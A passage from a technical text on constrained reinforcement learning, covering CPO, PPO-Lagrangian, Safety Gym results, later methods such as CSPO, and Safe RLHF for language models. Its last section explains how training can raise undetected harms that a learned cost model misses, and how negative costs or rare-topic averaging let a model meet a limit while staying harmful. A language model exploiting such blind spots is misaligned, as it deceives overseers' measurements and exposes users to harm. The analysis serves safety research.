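Here D̄ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities change. The policies within distance ρ form the trust region, where the learner relies on its surrogates.

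Solving this exactly is too slow for a network with thousands of weights. CPO replaces the surrogate reward and cost with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one. The resulting problem has only one unknown per constraint, plus one more. CPO then shortens the proposed step until the sampled estimates satisfy both conditions. If no step inside the trust region can meet the approximate cost limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes a recovery step that lowers the cost as much as the trust region allows.

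Suppose the policy has one parameter, and raising it by 1 raises the reward by 1 and the cost by 0.5. The trust region allows a change of at most 0.2 in either direction.

| Cost relative to limit | Change in parameter | Predicted cost afterwards | What determines the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 below | +0.2 | 0.10 below | Trust region |
| 0.05 below | +0.1 | At the limit | Cost limit |
| 0.05 above | −0.1 | At the limit | Cost limit |
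| 0.20 above | −0.2 | 0.10 above | Recovery step |

Achiam and colleagues prove that, if the update has a solution and CPO finds it exactly, the new policy satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\rho}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε_c is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. The second term covers the error from averaging over the wrong states. It does not build up over many updates, because each one starts with a new measurement of the cost.

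At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400ε_c. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε_c is below about 0.07. To guarantee that a policy exceeds the cost limit by at most 1 unit when ε_c is 1, ρ would have to be about five in a billion. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that leaves room for the whole error in advance, which keeps every policy feasible if the first one is. They did not use it because its steps would be too small.

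In the CPO experiments, a point, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid had to run in circles without leaving a safe strip. The point and the ant also had to collect apples among bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit on all five combinations of robot and task, over five or ten training runs each. For most combinations, however, this cost included a learned estimate of the risk of entering an unsafe state soon, which served as a safety margin. Without it, CPO kept the true cost only approximately within the limit. Fixed penalties were hard to tune. When the ant ran in circles, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, while a weight of 5 stopped it from earning any reward.

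### PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian is simpler. It runs the policy, estimates the reward and cost advantages, and takes several gradient steps to make actions with a high A_r − λA_c more likely. PPO removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. The algorithm then adjusts the multiplier λ as in the basic primal-dual loop.

CPO calculates a new multiplier at every update, whereas PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the previous one. If each update adds 0.05 times the excess cost, an excess of 20 raises the multiplier by 1. If the robot then learns a fast but dangerous way of running that needs a multiplier of 30, PPO-Lagrangian may take 30 updates to reach it. Achiam and colleagues saw this with a similar primal-dual method, which roughly met the cost limit until around iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose sharply.

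*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* reduces the delay with a technique from control engineering. The ordinary multiplier responds only to the accumulated excess. The paper adds terms for the current excess and for how fast the cost is changing, which dampen the oscillations.

PPO-Lagrangian has no counterpart to CPO's bound on the cost of the next policy. The closest theorem, by Paternain and colleagues, assumes that the policy step nearly maximises the Lagrangian before the multiplier changes. A few gradient steps on one batch of data usually fall well short of that.

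### Where the algorithms depart from the theorems

CPO's bound assumes exact values for the cost and the advantages, but a real learner estimates both. In a typical experiment, a batch of 30,000 steps contains 30 episodes of 1,000 steps. Suppose a policy has a cost of 100 in a third of its episodes and no cost in the rest. Its average cost is 33, above a limit of 25. But in about one batch in six, at most seven of the 30 episodes incur the cost, and the measured average falls below the limit. CPO then treats the policy as safe and may raise its cost.

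The advantages come from a second neural network that predicts future costs, so they contain bias as well as noise. More data reduces the noise but does not necessarily remove the bias. The linear approximation adds another error, which grows with the step size.

Cost may also be defined differently in the theorem and the experiments. CPO's bound covers discounted cost, while benchmarks usually limit the undiscounted total. If a robot is unsafe in 2.5% of steps and each unsafe step has a cost of 1, its total cost over 1,000 steps is 25, but its discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is about 2.5.

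Action filters and De Franco and colleagues' cap on risky assets avoid these problems, because their guarantees do not depend on the network's weights.

### Results on Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of simulated tasks. A robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding various hazards, whose positions change in every episode. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared algorithms on 18 of these tasks, with three training runs each. The limit was an average cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. They scaled the results so that ordinary PPO, which ignores the cost, scores 1 for both its return and its excess over the limit:

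| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

TRPO is an older algorithm that, like CPO, uses a trust region. Ray and colleagues were surprised to find that CPO broke the limit on almost every task, even though it has the stronger theoretical guarantee. They attribute this to approximation errors and suggest that their tasks were harder than those in the 2017 paper. They also left out the learned risk estimate that the 2017 paper had used as a safety margin.

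The Lagrangian methods respected the limit much better but often had low returns. On the six tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had an average return of zero. CPO's return on those tasks was about half of PPO's, and its excess cost was slightly higher, even though PPO had no constraint. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and caution that the results may not show each algorithm at its best.

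### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since extended Safety Gym, for example in *GUARD* (2023) and in Safety Gymnasium, which also includes walking and running robots that must stay under a set speed. Many recent comparisons still use Safety Gym's original limit of 25.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose IP3O, an algorithm that rewards the agent for staying below the limit and penalises it for going above. They report fewer violations overall than the other methods on two of three sets of tasks, and slightly more than the best method on the third. The third set was navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, for which they had chosen a weak incentive, and they acknowledge that the policy often exceeded the limit there.

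They also present a theorem that their method has the same solution as the original constrained problem whenever the penalty weight is at least the optimal multiplier. The two delivery routes are a counterexample. The optimal multiplier there is 100, but with a weight of 200 and the incentive setting from the navigation tasks, the bonus for extra safety outweighs the reward. The robot always takes the long route, which is safe but earns 6, while the best feasible solution earns 7.

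Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, compared 12 methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each. Their own method, CSPO, adds a temporary correction to the multiplier whenever the cost exceeds the limit. The correction is smaller where the cost reacts strongly to changes in the weights, so that the policy doesn't overshoot. The table gives the final return and cost on seven of the tasks, averaged over the middle half of the results:

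| Task | CSPO: return / cost | PPO-Lagrangian: return / cost | CPO: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,213 / 18.3 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 |
| Car, buttons | 0.70 / 23.4 | 0.52 / 25.8 | 0.85 / 33.3 |
| Car, goals | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 26.7 / 27.4 |
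| Point, buttons | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 7.0 / 25.0 |
| Point, goals | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 22.6 / 26.9 |

CPO exceeded the limit on four of these nine tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on three, mostly by small amounts, while CSPO stayed within it on all nine. CSPO's advantage in return is less certain. Its confidence interval overlaps PPO-Lagrangian's on both car tasks, and on the half-cheetah running task an older method, FOCOPS, earned 2,871 within the limit, compared with 2,008 for CSPO. Belouadah and colleagues also used a different correction strength for navigation than for running.

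Even CSPO exceeded the limit during training. With the humanoid, breaches lasted an average of 2.3 training rounds where the cost changed little with the weights, and 6.2 where it changed sharply. The paper's convergence theorem proves only that training approaches a point where small changes to the weights no longer help, and that point may be far from the best feasible policy.

### What a limit of 25 implies about collisions

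In Safety Gym, the cost is normally 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. At an average cost of 25 per episode, the probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode can range from 2.5% to 100%, depending on how the unsafe steps are spread over episodes. Using the union bound to guarantee a probability of at most 5% would require an average cost limit of 0.05, which is 500 times stricter.

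An unsafe step is also not necessarily a collision. In the easier constrained version of the goal task, the cost function penalizes the robot for driving through circles painted on the floor, but not for hitting the one vase it could hit. In the running tasks, the cost function measures speed.

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, report the probability of entering an unsafe state instead of the expected cost. For one task in which a car had to reach a goal, they reduced the simulator to a table of 170 states and trained each method 100 times. The probability of entering an unsafe state over 60 decisions was zero with their method and high with two methods based on constraints on future safety.

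This measure is more useful to an operator who wants to know how often a robot fails. But the result does not show that a neural network can reach zero, because the learner used a table, the obstacles never moved, and one action was a shield that blocked dangerous moves. Lin and colleagues' proof of safety covers only the policy that the learner approaches in the limit, not exploration or the policies produced by finite training.

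### Language models with a limit on harm

Developers can train a language model in the same framework, with helpfulness as the reward and harmfulness as the cost. Ray and colleagues suggested that methods for learning a reward from human judgements could also be used to learn a cost. They expected a learned cost to transfer between tasks better than a learned reward, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building.

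Dai, Pan and colleagues applied this idea to chatbots in *Safe RLHF* (2023). In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies with high scores. Dai and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model R on the first set of judgements and a cost model C on the second, with positive costs for harmful replies and negative costs for safe ones. The language model then had to solve

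$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le d ,$$

where x is a prompt and y is the model's reply. They used PPO with a multiplier. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies on their test prompts had dropped from 53.08% to 2.45%. Chua and colleagues' method for language agents goes further by inferring the costs from demonstrations.

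The zero duality gap result still applies when the cost is a learned model, because it requires only bounded scores and a policy that satisfies the constraint with some margin. A language model also has an advantage over a robot policy that draws actions from a bell curve, because it assigns a separate probability to every possible next word or part of a word. But small errors add up over a long reply. If the probabilities differ by ε = 0.001 at each of 500 steps, up to a quarter of the replies could be different.

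For neural-network policies, the feasibility guarantee applies only to the learned cost. Suppose the cost model fails to detect harmful replies that give false medical advice in a polite tone, and these make up 1% of the original model's output. Testing the cost model on that output would show an error rate of only 1%. But if such replies score well for helpfulness, training makes them more common without raising the measured cost.

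A limit on how far training can move the language model also limits this damage. If the trained model is at most κ times as likely as the original to give any particular reply, then

$$\Pr{}_{\text{trained}}(\text{overlooked harm})\le\kappa\,\Pr{}_{\text{original}}(\text{overlooked harm}).$$

For example, a system that draws 20 replies from the original model and returns the one with the highest score has a κ of at most 20. If the cost model fails to detect harm in 1% of the original replies, up to 20% of the selected replies may contain undetected harm. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but that penalty limits the average departure and does not cap κ for individual replies.

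Negative costs create another loophole. If 90% of replies have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one reply in ten is harmful. Assigning a cost of 1 to harmful replies and 0 to all others avoids this, because the expected cost is then the probability of a harmful reply, as it was the probability of failure for a robot whose episode ends at the first collision. It is still an average over prompts, so a model can meet the limit while giving harmful answers to most questions on a rare topic.

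Safety during training is less of a problem for a chatbot than for a robot, because developers can keep the practice replies away from users. They can also have people, rather than the cost model, judge a fresh sample of the finished model's replies. As with a robot's test runs, about 3,000 replies without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 0.1%. This bound holds for any neural network, but only for prompts drawn from the same source as the sample and for harms that the judges recognise.
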